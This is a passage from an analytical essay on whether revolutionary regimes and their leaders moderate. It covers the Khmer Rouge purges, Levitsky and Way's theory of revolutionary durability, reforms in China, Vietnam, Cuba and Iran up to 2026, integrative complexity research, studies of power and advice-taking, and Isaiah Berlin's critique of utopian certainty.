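Mao could apparently moderate the policy when the idea was his own, but once a rival had proposed it, moderation looked like surrender. Economic collapse eventually forced the party to retreat, and in 1961 it closed the communal canteens and let peasants farm small private plots. Mao accepted some of the blame at a conference in early 1962, but four years later he launched the Cultural Revolution. Red Guards tortured Peng, and the party purged Liu Shaoqi, who had led the recovery.

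In July 1937, Stalin secretly ordered each region of the Soviet Union to meet one quota of people to shoot and another of people to send to camps. Local police chiefs asked for larger quotas, and Moscow usually granted them. The police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. Stalin halted the mass operations in November 1938 and blamed their excesses on enemies within the police. He later had the former police chief, Nikolai Yezhov, shot. Blaming the police let Stalin stop the purge without admitting any fault in the idea behind it.

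The French revolutionaries ended the Terror themselves. In June 1794 they passed a law that denied defendants a lawyer and made death the only penalty. Over the next seven weeks the Paris tribunal sent about 1,400 people to the guillotine, more than in the previous fifteen months, even though French armies were now winning the war that had been used to justify the emergency. On 26 July Maximilien Robespierre told the National Convention, the elected assembly, that some of its members were conspirators, but refused to name them. Many deputies concluded that he meant them. They had him arrested the next day and executed the day after.

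Several of the men who overthrew Robespierre had organised massacres in the provinces, and they acted mostly to save their own lives. The Convention still met in public and voted, so frightened deputies could discover that they were a majority. Cambodia's party had no such assembly, so officials who feared for their lives had little choice but to wait, kill themselves or flee. Some Eastern Zone commanders fled to Vietnam, and one of them, Heng Samrin, became head of the new government after Vietnam invaded Cambodia.

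Economic collapse curbed the regime's extremism in China, as did an order from the dictator in the Soviet Union, a revolt by the leaders' colleagues in France and a foreign army in Cambodia. Only Mao's retreat may have involved a leader changing his mind, and it was partial and short-lived.

### Was ideology the cause?

The political scientist Eelco van der Maat (2020) argues instead, in *Genocidal Consolidation*, that the leaders were mainly trying to survive. In his account, rulers kill civilians to secure power against strong rivals within the regime. The killing forces local officials either to take part or to object, which reveals whom they support. The leader can then replace the objectors with his own people, and a rival who has lost his local base is easy to remove. This would explain why the killing starts while those rivals are still strong. Mass violence provokes resistance and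 purges can provoke coups, so a ruler who only wanted to remake society would be safer securing power first.

This explains some details that ideology doesn't explain well. Pol Pot took rice most ruthlessly from the Northwest, a rival's territory. The *Genocidal Consolidation Web Appendix* adds that the Khmer Rouge moved city people into areas that rivals controlled, then targeted them along with the locals. It also says that the group marked for death grew from city dwellers to anyone who was a "Khmer with a Vietnamese mind", a category that could include almost any inconvenient official.

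However, a leader who cared only about survival would hardly have torn apart the army in the Eastern Zone while Vietnam was preparing to invade through it. It is also unclear how many of the victims were rivals in any ordinary sense. Pol Pot may have counted Vorn Vet as a threat only because he believed in a conspiracy, in which case ideology and rivalry are parts of the same explanation. This is compatible with the 2020 article, which accepts that ideology can shape how leaders perceive threats. *Elite Rivalry, Mass Killing and Genocide in Authoritarian Regimes* (Van der Maat, 2024) goes further and argues that mass killing is not ideological at all, but the Cambodian case doesn't support that claim.

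War probably sped up the purges more than it started them. The threat from Vietnam was real, and the meetings of Division 170 became more vicious as the fighting intensified. But the party had emptied the cities and begun killing former officials in the first weeks of peace, and it arrested Koy Thuon before the heaviest fighting.

The historian Ben Kiernan gives more weight to racial nationalism, and the tribunal's findings on minorities partly support him. In 1978, guards at a prison in the village of Trea checked which detainees were Cham, a mostly Muslim minority, then killed the Cham and spared the others. In mixed families, the party targeted Vietnamese mothers and their children but not Khmer fathers, because it thought Vietnamese ethnicity passed through the mother. Yet most of the regime's victims were Khmer, so racism can explain why the regime chose some of its targets but not why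 it killed so many people.

For *They Will Rot the Society, Rot the Party, and Rot the Army*, first published online in 2016, Williams and Neilsen (2019) interviewed 58 former Khmer Rouge cadres to study "toxification", propaganda that describes people as microbes or cancers whose existence is lethal to society. They concluded that such ideas made violence seem legitimate but did not motivate individuals to commit it. Handley (2016), in *Study examines Khmer Rouge rationale*, lists the motives they found instead: obedience, status, coercion, survival and personal quarrels. Many cadres had joined to support Prince Sihanouk, the deposed ruler allied with the communists, or to find a better life. Timothy Williams told Handley that low-level cadres "were not committed to a communist utopia at all".

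People who took part in mass murder have an obvious reason to say, forty years later, that they never believed in it. Still, few of the cadres had much education, and Path and Kanavou likewise found that local members understood little of the party's doctrine. If this is right, the Khmer Rouge didn't need many devoted actors. A small leadership that believed in its plan, and believed that enemies must be wrecking it, could set up a system in which most people obeyed out of ordinary fear. The leaders' convictions then mattered far more than their followers' did, so it matters whether the leaders ever changed them.

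### What the surviving leaders said

In 1981 the Khmer Rouge, by then fighting a guerrilla war from the Thai border, said they had dissolved the Communist Party, and their spokesmen claimed to support a market economy. They needed foreign backing against Vietnam, and the same men stayed in charge. Pol Pot told an interviewer in 1997 that the movement had made mistakes but that his conscience was clear, because it had saved Cambodia from Vietnam. He died the next year without facing the tribunal. The leaders admitted that many people had died, and disagreed with their accusers mainly about who was to blame. Country Studies' *Revolutionary Terror* gives Pol Pot's estimate of the deaths as 800,000 and Khieu Samphan's as 1 million.

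Nuon Chea told the court in 2011 that the Khmer Rouge were not criminals and had been defending the country from Vietnam. Two years later he expressed remorse to the victims and accepted moral responsibility, but he denied ordering the crimes and blamed disloyal subordinates, so he still held the belief in traitors that had driven the purges. Khieu Samphan said he had been a figurehead, and in 2017 he rejected the word "murderer". The court convicted both men of genocide in 2018.

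Duch came closest to changing his mind. He had become a Christian in the 1990s, and at his trial he admitted responsibility for the deaths at S-21 and asked the survivors for forgiveness. But on the last day he asked the judges to release him. He had also run a prison under orders, so he had less of the revolution to disown than the men who designed it.

Ieng Sary, Pol Pot's brother-in-law and former foreign minister, left the Khmer Rouge in August 1996 and took thousands of fighters with him. The circumstances suggest a bargain rather than a change of belief. China had stopped supplying the Khmer Rouge, his influence had declined, and Pol Pot's faction had accused him of stealing its money. The government let him keep control of Pailin, a border district rich in gems and timber, and the king granted him a pardon from the death sentence that a Vietnamese-backed court had imposed in 1979.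 He blamed the killings on Pol Pot and said he had nothing to regret. The Khmer Rouge tribunal charged him anyway, and he died in 2013 before it reached a verdict.

Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees who held their land sacred became angrier when researchers added money to a hypothetical peace deal. Ieng Sary, by contrast, accepted a real deal on excellent terms. Either the revolution had never been sacred to him or it had stopped being sacred during the previous twenty years, and he never said which.

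## Do regimes born in violent revolution moderate, or only last?

The Khmer Rouge regime lasted less than four years, which is unusually short for a government born in revolution. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, and the revolutionary regimes in China, Vietnam and Cuba are still in power. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of their book on revolutions and dictatorship, Levitsky and Way (2022) try to explain why such regimes tend to last.

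They define a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime from below, in which the old state collapses and the new rulers try to transform society. The definition excludes military coups, as well as the Nazis and Italian fascists, who took office with the help of existing institutions. They count twenty revolutionary regimes since 1900, all authoritarian and seventeen of them left-leaning.

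### How making enemies can strengthen a regime

New revolutionary governments are usually weak, because the old army and bureaucracy have fallen apart. Cautious rulers in that position would look for allies. Revolutionaries often seize property, attack religion or support revolts abroad instead. Levitsky and Way think ideology explains most of this, since it is far too risky to make sense as a way of keeping power. It provokes resistance at home and abroad, and a civil or foreign war followed seventeen of the twenty revolutions. A regime that survives such a conflict tends to gain three supports:

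- A cohesive elite, because leaders who feel besieged treat defection as treason.
- A strong and loyal coercive force, because revolutionaries build and command the new army and police.
- No rival centres of power, because war gives the rulers a reason and the means to destroy other parties, landowners and independent churches.

In the Democracy Paradox interview *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes*, Way compares Mao with his rival Chiang Kai-shek. Chiang built a Chinese state fairly quickly in the 1920s by making deals with warlords. Mao took on the landowners as well as the foreign powers, and his party was lucky to escape destruction in the mid-1930s. The struggle left the party with a very united leadership.

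Revolutionary regimes can follow three paths:

| Path | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Durable radicals | Radical policy provokes a conflict, and the regime survives it | Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba, Iran |
| Early deaths | Radical policy provokes a conflict that destroys the regime | Finland (1918), Hungary (1919), Cambodia (1979), Afghanistan (2001) |
| Accommodation | The rulers drop or soften radical policies to avoid a conflict | Algeria, Bolivia, Guinea-Bissau, Nicaragua |

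Accommodation brings peace at first but leaves the regime without the three supports. In Guinea-Bissau, moderates became dominant soon after independence in 1974 and made peace with Portugal, the former colonial power. The country seemed more stable than Angola and Mozambique, where radicals faced insurgencies, but it had a coup in 1980 and the regime fell in 1999. The radicals in Angola and Mozambique are still in power.

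The theory is better at explaining why some regimes last than at predicting which ones will, because a radical regime fits one of its paths if it falls quickly and another if it lasts. Levitsky and Way suggest that small, exposed states are more likely to fall, but they admit that four early collapses are too few to generalise from.

### How much longer do revolutionary regimes last?

Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, tested the theory on 355 authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. On average, revolutionary regimes lasted nearly three times as long as the others and broke down at barely a fifth of the annual rate. About 71% survived thirty years or more, compared with 19% of the others.

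A threefold lifespan would seem to imply a third of the breakdown rate, not a fifth. The two figures differ because many regimes were still in power when the data ended. Finland and Hungary fell too quickly to enter the main data, which leaves 18 revolutionary regimes:

| | Revolutionary | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | 18 | 337 |
| Still in power at the end of the data | 9 | 46 |
| Broke down | 9 (50%) | 291 (86%) |

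The annual breakdown rate is the number of breakdowns divided by the total years in power. This equals the share of regimes that broke down divided by their average time in power. If the other regimes lasted *L* years on average and the revolutionary ones 3*L*, then the revolutionary rate as a fraction of the other rate is:

(0.50 ÷ 3*L*) ÷ (0.86 ÷ *L*) = 0.50 ÷ (3 × 0.86) ≈ 0.19

The threefold figure understates the difference because it treats regimes that survived past 2015, such as China's, as though they had ended that year. The breakdown rate avoids this problem, but it is based on only nine breakdowns of revolutionary regimes.

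Lachapelle and colleagues found that revolutionary regimes had about a quarter of other regimes' risk of breaking down in a given year. They controlled for income and growth, which might also help regimes last, as well as for population and oil and gas production. Revolutionary regimes also had about a 43% lower risk of a coup attempt.

The estimate is less secure when the comparison also adjusts for regime type, such as party or military rule. Excluding the four longest-lived revolutionary regimes (Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam) then makes the effect statistically insignificant at the 5% level. This test is harsh because it removes the theory's best examples and because revolutions often create the strong parties that the comparison adjusts for. Still, any result about 18 regimes depends heavily on a few of them.

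The evidence on armies is also mixed. Lachapelle and colleagues estimated how large several countries' armed forces would have been without a revolution. Cuba's forces grew well beyond the estimate, but on average those of China, Iran and Nicaragua did not. If revolution protects regimes through their armies, the armies' loyalty probably matters more than their size.

### Is it revolution or communism?

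Only six of the twenty regimes developed all three supports, according to a review of *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023). Five were communist (the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Albania), and many scholars would also count the sixth, Angola, as communist. Angola's score is itself doubtful, since an opposition party now holds more than 40% of the seats in its parliament. Mexico and Iran lasted for decades without all three supports, and Algeria lasted with only one. Communist rule, with its party cells and state-run economy, may therefore explain much of the durability that Levitsky and Way attribute to revolution.

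The reviewer also objects that the book leaves out 13 regimes because they were under foreign control. Of the nine that were communist, scholars usually consider three revolutionary (Mongolia, North Korea and Laos) and the other six, all in Eastern Europe, non-revolutionary. The reviewer judges that most of those six had all three supports without having had a revolution.

The 2020 statistics resolve part of this objection. When Lachapelle and colleagues controlled for regime type, communist rule and communist governments installed from abroad, revolutionary regimes still had less than a third of other regimes' risk of breakdown. The East European governments also collapsed soon after Moscow stopped backing them, so their own supports may have been weaker than they looked. However, Levitsky and Way write that every communist regime that survived into this century was born of violent revolution.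 That is true only if North Korea and Laos count as revolutionary, and neither is on their list of twenty revolutionary regimes.

Some other factor could cause both revolution and durability. Levitsky and Way reply that revolutions happen where states are weak or collapsing, which should make the next regime fragile. This is a good argument against state strength as the common cause, but a movement capable of winning a revolution may already be unusually disciplined, and that could explain why its regime lasts. Cuba and Mexico are evidence against this explanation, because their ruling parties did not exist until years after the revolutionaries had won.

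Levitsky and Way's measure of cohesion has a weakness that seems harder to fix. They count an elite as cohesive if senior figures rarely defect, so the measure can't distinguish committed officials from terrified ones. They treat the purges of Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot as signs of cohesion because no rival faction broke away. Ieng Sary, the former Khmer Rouge foreign minister, later acknowledged that the regime had made up the conspiracies against Pol Pot to justify its purges. This supports their view that the victims were mostly loyal, but fear could also explain why officials didn't defect.

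### Market reform in China and Vietnam

Levitsky and Way count a regime as continuous while the same party, coalition or clique stays in power. By this standard China has had one regime since 1949, although the Communist Party encouraged the killing of landlords in its first years in power and now governs a country with hundreds of billionaires. Doctrines can also outlive a regime. The Taliban lost Kabul in 2001 and retook it twenty years later with many of the same aims.

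Levitsky and Way expect ambition and patronage to replace belief as the founders die and threats recede. Elite cohesion and the willingness to fire on crowds decay first, while the regime's surveillance and control of the army last much longer.

China changed most after Mao died in 1976. His successors soon arrested his closest radical allies, and by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, was the dominant figure. Over the next few years the party broke up the communes, let households farm for profit and opened coastal zones to foreign investors. In the early 2000s it began admitting private business owners as members.

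Deng set limits on reform from the start, saying in 1979 that the party's leadership and the socialist road were not open to question. In 1989 the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, to end the protests in Beijing. The party changed its economic means almost completely. In practice it also abandoned one of its ends, a society without private capitalists, though officially it has only postponed that goal. The party's monopoly of power, originally a means to that goal, was the one thing the reformers would not give up. Poverty and the chaos of the Cultural Revolution were reasons for reform, but nobody could act on them until Mao died, so the change came more from replacing leaders than from leaders changing their minds.

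Vietnam is a better candidate for a real change of mind. In the 1960s Truong Chinh, one of the party's leading theorists, condemned a provincial experiment that let households farm under contract. He became party leader in July 1986, after Le Duan's death, when inflation was several hundred per cent a year. He then argued for market reforms, which a party congress approved that December. The crisis forced the party to act, but it doesn't fully explain why a man of 79 came to support the kind of policy he had once condemned. As in China, the party revised its means but kept its monopoly of power.

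Neither party has lost power as a result so far. Way says in the Democracy Paradox interview that China's capitalists have an enormous stake in the regime and no interest in overthrowing it. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, by contrast, loosened control of politics as well as the economy, and his party lost power. Other ruling parties could easily conclude that economic doctrine is the only doctrine they can safely revise.

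### Mexico's institutional revolution

Mexico's revolutionaries had less doctrine to give up because they shared no single ideology. Levitsky and Way describe them as pragmatists who abandoned radical measures as soon as it was politically expedient. President Lázaro Cárdenas broke up large estates and nationalised oil in the 1930s, but later governments slowed land reform and courted business. After a debt crisis in 1982 they sold state companies, and in 1992 they ended the constitutional commitment to redistribute land.

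Mexico's ruling party still called itself the Institutional Revolutionary Party, though it had kept its slogans longer than its policies. Under pressure from the opposition, it accepted fairer electoral rules, and in 2000, 85 years after the regime began, it lost the presidency and handed over power. The rulers of China and Vietnam have kept their monopoly on power. Mexico's regime was the longest-lived of the twenty and one of the least ideological, so a revolutionary regime evidently doesn't need a firm doctrine to last.

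### Cuba under pressure

Cuba's reforms look more like Lenin's New Economic Policy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the government legalised the dollar, allowed some private business, redistributed most state land and invited foreign investment. The introduction to *Cuba's postponed transition* (Triana Cordoví, Pérez-Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) notes that the government presented these steps in 1993–94 as a response to the crisis, and that they slowed when the crisis seemed to ease.

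The same thing may be happening again on a larger scale. In June 2026, the party leadership held an extraordinary meeting to approve measures opening up the economy under American pressure (Rey Maté, 2026, *La cúpula de Cuba se reúne de forma extraordinaria para aprobar medidas*). The package contained 176 measures. In his closing speech, the president called for urgent economic change but also affirmed "the continuity of the socialist Revolution" (Díaz-Canel Bermúdez, 2026, *‘There is no sovereignty with empty plates’*).

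By November the party's Secretariat was visiting the central bank to check on progress, the Cuban state outlet Cubadebate reported in *PCC evalúa la implementación de las transformaciones económicas en el Banco Central* (2026). The foreign minister, Bruno Rodríguez, said talks with Washington were continuing without much result. He called the fuel blockade against Cuba an act of war and refused to accept political change as a condition (Cubadebate, *Bruno Rodríguez*, 2026). *Cuban Regime Bets on Outlasting Trump While Citizens Struggle to Survive* (Rojas, 2026) relays a CNN report that Havana's strategy is to hold out until the next American administration.

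Shortages and outside pressure have therefore forced the Cuban government to change its methods, but its stated goals are the same. The precedent of the 1990s suggests that it might slow or reverse the reforms if the pressure lifted. The party has kept its control of politics even under Miguel Díaz-Canel, who was born after the revolution.

### Iran and the war of 2026

Iran's rulers had retreated before, in 1988, when the regime's founder, Ayatollah Khomeini, accepted a ceasefire after eight years of war with Iraq. He compared the decision to drinking poison. Military exhaustion forced him to accept it, and he didn't pretend to have changed his mind. The regime kept clerical rule and its hostility to the United States and Israel, while its more pragmatic presidents tried to open the economy or negotiate over the nuclear programme.

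On 28 February 2026 an American and Israeli strike killed Khomeini's successor, Ali Khamenei, and injured Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who became supreme leader. *Tehran Games* (Azizi 2026) reports that Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since the strike and communicates in writing or through deputies. In August he put Mohsen Rezaei in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. Rezaei, now 72, commanded the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's own military force, during the war with Iraq.

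Other appointments that month empowered a new group of hardliners, according to *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026). Former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures told Perry that the Guards may now dominate key decisions (*Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, 2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian was still calling for a negotiated solution in late August, according to Fortune's *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (2026). On 30 November, however, Rezaei said that the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports, would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions, including an end to the American naval blockade and the release of frozen Iranian assets.

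The war has made the regime's foreign policy more hardline and its leadership more military. It has also shown how much of the original doctrine the rulers will sacrifice to stay in power. The revolution overthrew a hereditary monarchy, yet the supreme leadership has now passed from father to son. The Week's *What is Iran's ‘Third Republic’?* (2026) argues that loud displays over the nuclear programme and allied militias have replaced real revolutionary zeal, and that the regime will survive mainly through repression. If so, the regime has abandoned the goal of abolishing hereditary power but kept the slogans. But its leaders are taking large risks by keeping a vital strait closed during a blockade, and it is hard to tell from outside whether they are doing so for doctrine, national pride or their own safety.

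Levitsky and Way's theory implied that Iran's regime would probably survive a war, though it did not predict this one. They had listed Iran among the durable cases and argued that outside threats slow the loss of unity among elites. The regime then lost its leader and fought for months without collapsing, and its factions have kept serving it while quarrelling over policy. Its survival is better evidence for the theory than the older cases because it came after they published.

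Surviving the bombing is still a fairly easy test, because many governments do. Hostile forces captured the capital of all four regimes that collapsed early, but they have not captured Tehran. *Survival Is Not Strength* (Mina 2026) adds that a regime can survive a war without becoming stronger or more legitimate. The harder test will come when the founding generation, which includes Rezaei, is gone. The theory predicts that their successors will be less united and less willing to shoot protesters.

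## Do revolutionary leaders think more flexibly once they hold power?

Revolutionary leaders ask people to risk their lives, and a simple story about good and evil helps them recruit. Once they govern, they have to set grain prices, keep allies and settle quarrels between ministries over money. In 1976 the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and A. D. Rank proposed that the revolutionaries who last are those who can shift from single-minded thinking before victory to more flexible thinking afterwards. They tested the idea by scoring what leaders had written and said.

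### Scoring a paragraph from one to seven

Integrative complexity is a score for how many sides of an issue a text recognises and how far it connects them. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) calls the first component differentiation, which means recognising more than one legitimate viewpoint or aspect of an issue. The second is integration, which means connecting them, for example by describing a trade-off, so it requires some differentiation.

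Suppose the members of a revolutionary government are discussing whether to seize grain from peasants. These invented statements would score roughly as follows:

| Score | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Peasants who hide grain are starving the workers. We must seize every sack, and only a traitor could object." | It accepts only one view as legitimate. |
| 3 | "Seizing grain will feed the cities this winter. On the other hand, the peasants have families to feed too." | It recognises two considerations but doesn't connect them. |
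| 5 | "The more grain we seize now, the less the peasants will sow in spring. We must accept some hunger this winter to avoid a famine next year." | It connects the two through a trade-off. |

A statement scoring 7 would combine several such trade-offs, perhaps by explaining how the right amount to seize depends on the harvest, the war and the railways. Even numbers mark transitions between levels. Scorers usually read single paragraphs without knowing who wrote them. Words such as "absolutely" may suggest a low score but don't determine it. The three scorers for Tetlock's *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons* (1984) agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.84.

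The score depends on how people reason, regardless of what they conclude. The speaker who scored 5 might still intend to abolish private farming as soon as the country can afford it, and Lenin defended the New Economic Policy on similar grounds. A high score is therefore better evidence that someone is flexible about means than that they are willing to reconsider their ends.

### Nineteen revolutionary leaders

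Suedfeld and Rank scored the complexity of letters, speeches and other texts by nineteen leaders of successful revolutions, from Cromwell's England to Castro's Cuba, and compared texts from before and after victory. They counted leaders as successful if they kept a high position until they retired voluntarily or died of natural causes. The successful leaders had generally moved from low complexity during the struggle to much higher complexity in government, while those who lost their positions had not.

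By this definition Stalin and Mao were both successes. The criterion measures political survival, which a leader can also achieve by killing rivals.

Nineteen leaders is a small sample, and leaders of the same revolution shared the same enemies and crises, so their cases aren't independent. The study also left out revolutionaries who lost, who may have been just as single-minded, so survivorship bias is possible.

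Success may also make leaders' thinking more complex. Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general, scored 4.60 at the battle of Antietam in 1862 and 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, when his army was short of men and supplies. Suedfeld and colleagues attribute such drops to severe and prolonged stress. Lee's score rose above its earlier levels as soon as he decided to surrender, and stayed there for the rest of his life. A revolutionary who is losing a power struggle is under stress too, so low complexity could be a result of losing as well as a cause.

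People who attack an established policy generally express themselves more simply than people who have to defend one. When revolutionaries fall from favour and become critics again, as Trotsky did, their writing would probably score lower for complexity even if their thinking had not changed.

### What happens when politicians enter and leave office

Democracies offer a better test because politicians move in and out of power without a revolution. In Canada, members of the governing party gave more complex speeches than opposition members did. When no party had a majority, both sides spoke in more complex terms, presumably because they needed each other's votes. Tetlock and two colleagues compared speeches from five US Congresses and found that liberal and moderate senators spoke more simply when conservatives were in control.

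Newly elected American presidents also tend to speak in more complex terms than they did as candidates, but the increase doesn't last. Felix Thoemmes and Lucian Conway (2007) scored State of the Union speeches by 41 presidents and found that complexity was usually highest early in the first term and then declined. This decline makes more sense if presidents simplify their message as the next election approaches than if holding office teaches them to think more flexibly, which should raise their scores with experience.

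A recent study by the Danish political scientist Frederik Hjorth tracked the same MPs in and out of ministerial office. Their speeches became less readable when they became ministers and returned to normal when they left, according to Cowley in PoliticsHome. The change also appeared in unscripted remarks, so civil servants' drafting can't explain it. Hjorth describes technocratic language as one of the drawbacks of accountability in government (University of Copenhagen, 2025).

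This is strong evidence that office changes how politicians talk, and that the change reverses. But readability differs from integrative complexity. A minister who said that "agricultural producers concealing commodities are perpetrating counter-revolutionary sabotage" would be hard to read but still score 1 for integrative complexity. Moreover, a comparison of speeches from five European countries found no systematic difference in linguistic complexity between government and opposition politicians.

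### Are leaders thinking or performing?

Tetlock raised the more basic objection that a speech may show the impression a leader wants to make. Simple language can signal firmness to an enemy, while complex language can make a leader seem reasonable. Before victory, a revolutionary needs recruits who are ready to fight. Afterwards, he or she may need to reassure engineers, foreign lenders and nervous officials. The scores could rise without any change in how the leader thinks.

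One way to test Tetlock's objection is to compare leaders' public and private statements, since leaders have less reason to perform in private. Two of the studies that Suedfeld and colleagues reviewed found the difference that the objection predicts, and three did not, including the study of revolutionaries. This supports Suedfeld and Rank, but not decisively, because leaders also want to impress the people they write letters to, and some expect historians to read their diaries.

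Other evidence suggests that the scores do partly reflect how people think. Novelists and scientists have written more simply during social crises, even when their subject was something else. Statements by governments planning a surprise attack have also become less complex, although sounding open-minded would have hidden their intentions better.

Audiences matter in autocracies too. Khokhlov and Baturo (2025), in *Autocratic Audiences and Linguistic Complexity*, found that Russian governors adjusted the difficulty of their language in policy addresses and social media posts to suit their audience, and simplified it when their strategic situation changed. The more effective communicators won promotion. A rise in complexity after a revolution probably reflects both new thinking and new tactics, and nobody has found a reliable way to separate them in historical texts.

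### Why abolitionists and defenders of slavery both scored low

Tetlock's research on ideology shows why a high score does not guarantee good judgment or decency. In 1983 he reported that United States senators with very conservative voting records made simpler policy statements than moderate or liberal senators, even after he controlled for party, age, education and the issues they discussed. This seemed to support an old theory that rigid thinking is especially common on the right, but the speeches were public, and the Senate had no far left to compare with the far right.

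The study of British MPs addressed both problems. Tetlock used transcripts of confidential interviews with 89 members of the House of Commons, whose views ranged from wanting to nationalise all major industries to opposing any government intervention in the economy. Moderate socialists scored highest, followed by moderate conservatives. Extreme socialists and extreme conservatives scored lowest, with no significant difference between them.

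Tetlock explains this by value pluralism. People who care much more about one value than another can resolve a conflict between them by playing down the weaker one, but people who care about both about equally have to think about trade-offs. Moderate socialists valued both freedom and equality highly, and these values often conflict in economic policy. In a later experiment, moderate liberals showed the most complex reasoning about paying higher taxes to help the poor, and moderate conservatives about paying them for defence. The complexity of people's reasoning depends partly on whether an issue brings their own values into conflict.

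Tetlock, David Armor and Randall Peterson (1994) applied the theory to the American debate over slavery before the Civil War. Abolitionists and defenders of slavery both scored lower on integrative complexity than moderates, who wanted to limit slavery or contain the dispute while preserving the Union. Tetlock, Peterson and Berry (1993), in *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers*, note that the compromises these moderates favoured would have permitted slavery in many states. The abolitionists were right that slavery was wrong, and treating the question as simple helped them reject those compromises.

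Neville Chamberlain's policy towards Nazi Germany was more complex than Churchill's, because it tried to balance deterrence with reassurance about legitimate German concerns. Most historians think Churchill understood Hitler better.

Complexity still has some advantages. In earlier forecasting tournaments cited by *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), an automated score for weighing opposing perspectives was among the best text-based predictors of a forecaster's accuracy. Morrison's *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024) scored the complexity of texts by American, British and Russian or Soviet heads of government over three centuries. In international crises, lower complexity was associated with more violence, hostility and deaths, but it did not significantly predict who started the violence or who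 fared better.

Value pluralism may also explain Suedfeld and Rank's result. Victory gives revolutionaries new things to care about, such as harvests, public order and their own survival in office. These compete with the doctrine, so leaders have to think about trade-offs they could ignore while fighting. They could do this without caring any less about the doctrine.

### Scoring leaders by computer

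Early samples were small partly because hand scoring is slow. Computers can now process far more text, and *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* reports that an automated system reproduced key findings from hand-scored presidential speeches. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) reports that language models can also match expert coders at rating how populist world leaders' speeches are.

Researchers have mostly used these tools to measure other qualities. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (2026) compares evidence-based with intuition-based language by combining ratings from several language models with a second measure. Dunbar (2025), in *Analysis of Authoritarian Rhetoric*, examined speeches that 45 authoritarian leaders gave before taking power, and found a high need for power, little candour and hostility towards out-groups. The analysis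 can't show whether power changed them because it doesn't include comparable speeches from their time in office.

Dowell (2014), in *Modeling Language Characteristics of Leaders in Authoritarian Regimes over Decades*, followed Castro, Mao and the Egyptian ruler Hosni Mubarak through their long careers, but measured the formality of their language rather than its integrative complexity. A related analysis, *Computational linguistics analysis of leaders during crises in authoritarian regimes*, found that the three men spoke more formally in crises. Integrative complexity often falls in crises, as it did among leaders before the First World War and the Korean War, so formality is a poor substitute for it.

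Changes in the conventions of public speaking could also distort comparisons across long periods. *Evolution of US Oral Political Language* (2026) found that the share of long words used by candidates in presidential debates fell from 1960 to 2024. In a computer analysis based on vocabulary, such a shift could look like a change in how leaders think.

### Does power make people less open to advice?

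Experiments on power point in a less hopeful direction than the study of revolutionaries. Researchers often measure openness to advice by asking people for a numerical estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise their own. The weight they give the advice is:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, hears an adviser say 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

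Kelly See and colleagues (2011) combined workplace surveys with experiments and found that people with more power took less advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgment. In one experiment, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers. Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick (2012) found that people who felt neutral or low in power gave experts' advice more weight than novices', while people who felt powerful discounted both. This discounting weakened when the researchers encouraged powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers.

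The replication record for this kind of research is mixed. Experimenters often create a feeling of power by asking participants to remember a time when they had power over someone. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in an influential 2006 paper that people who did this were worse at taking another person's perspective. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated one of the paper's experiments at some twenty universities and online, and did not find the effect. A larger replication also did not support the well-known claim that expansive "power poses" change people's hormones and appetite for risk.

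These failures are a reason for caution about the findings on advice that depend on similar methods, though they don't directly refute them. The workplace surveys avoid that problem, but they can't show whether power makes people ignore advice, because confident people who ignore advice may be more likely to be promoted. Remembering a moment of power for a few minutes is also very different from ruling a country for twenty years.

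Power would affect what people were willing to tell a ruler even if it had no effect on the ruler's psychology. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can trust what they report. The false grain reports of the Great Leap Forward are an example.

A leader's thinking could therefore become more complex even as the leader became harder to correct. Governing would confront them with more trade-offs, but their confidence and their subordinates' fear would reduce the influence of anyone who disagreed. The higher scores in Canada's minority parliaments suggest that politicians weigh more considerations when they need their opponents' consent. Revolutionary leaders who have destroyed every rival party no longer have that reason to weigh them.

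## Does certainty about a perfect society justify unlimited coercion?

Revolutionaries who destroy every rival party rarely think of themselves as criminals. In *A Message to the 21st Century*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1994) blamed the twentieth century's worst atrocities on an idea that let people "kill and maim with a tranquil conscience". He thought that fear, greed, tribal hatred and love of power had played a part in the crimes of Lenin, Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot, but had not caused them.

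### Berlin's argument in five steps

The idea is that all human problems have a solution. According to Berlin, people who truly believe this are led to an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The central questions of human life have one true answer, so a perfect society is possible.
2. We know what that society is and how to reach it.
3. Its worth has no limit.
4. Only stupid or malevolent people will resist once they have heard the truth.
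5. Therefore no cost is too high.

Berlin expected believers in a perfect society to try persuasion first, then restrictive laws, then coercion and finally, if necessary, terror. His earlier essay, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, explains why they would see so little need for politics. Where people agree about ends, only questions about means remain, and experts or machines can settle those. Objecting to the plan then looks like disputing a technical calculation.

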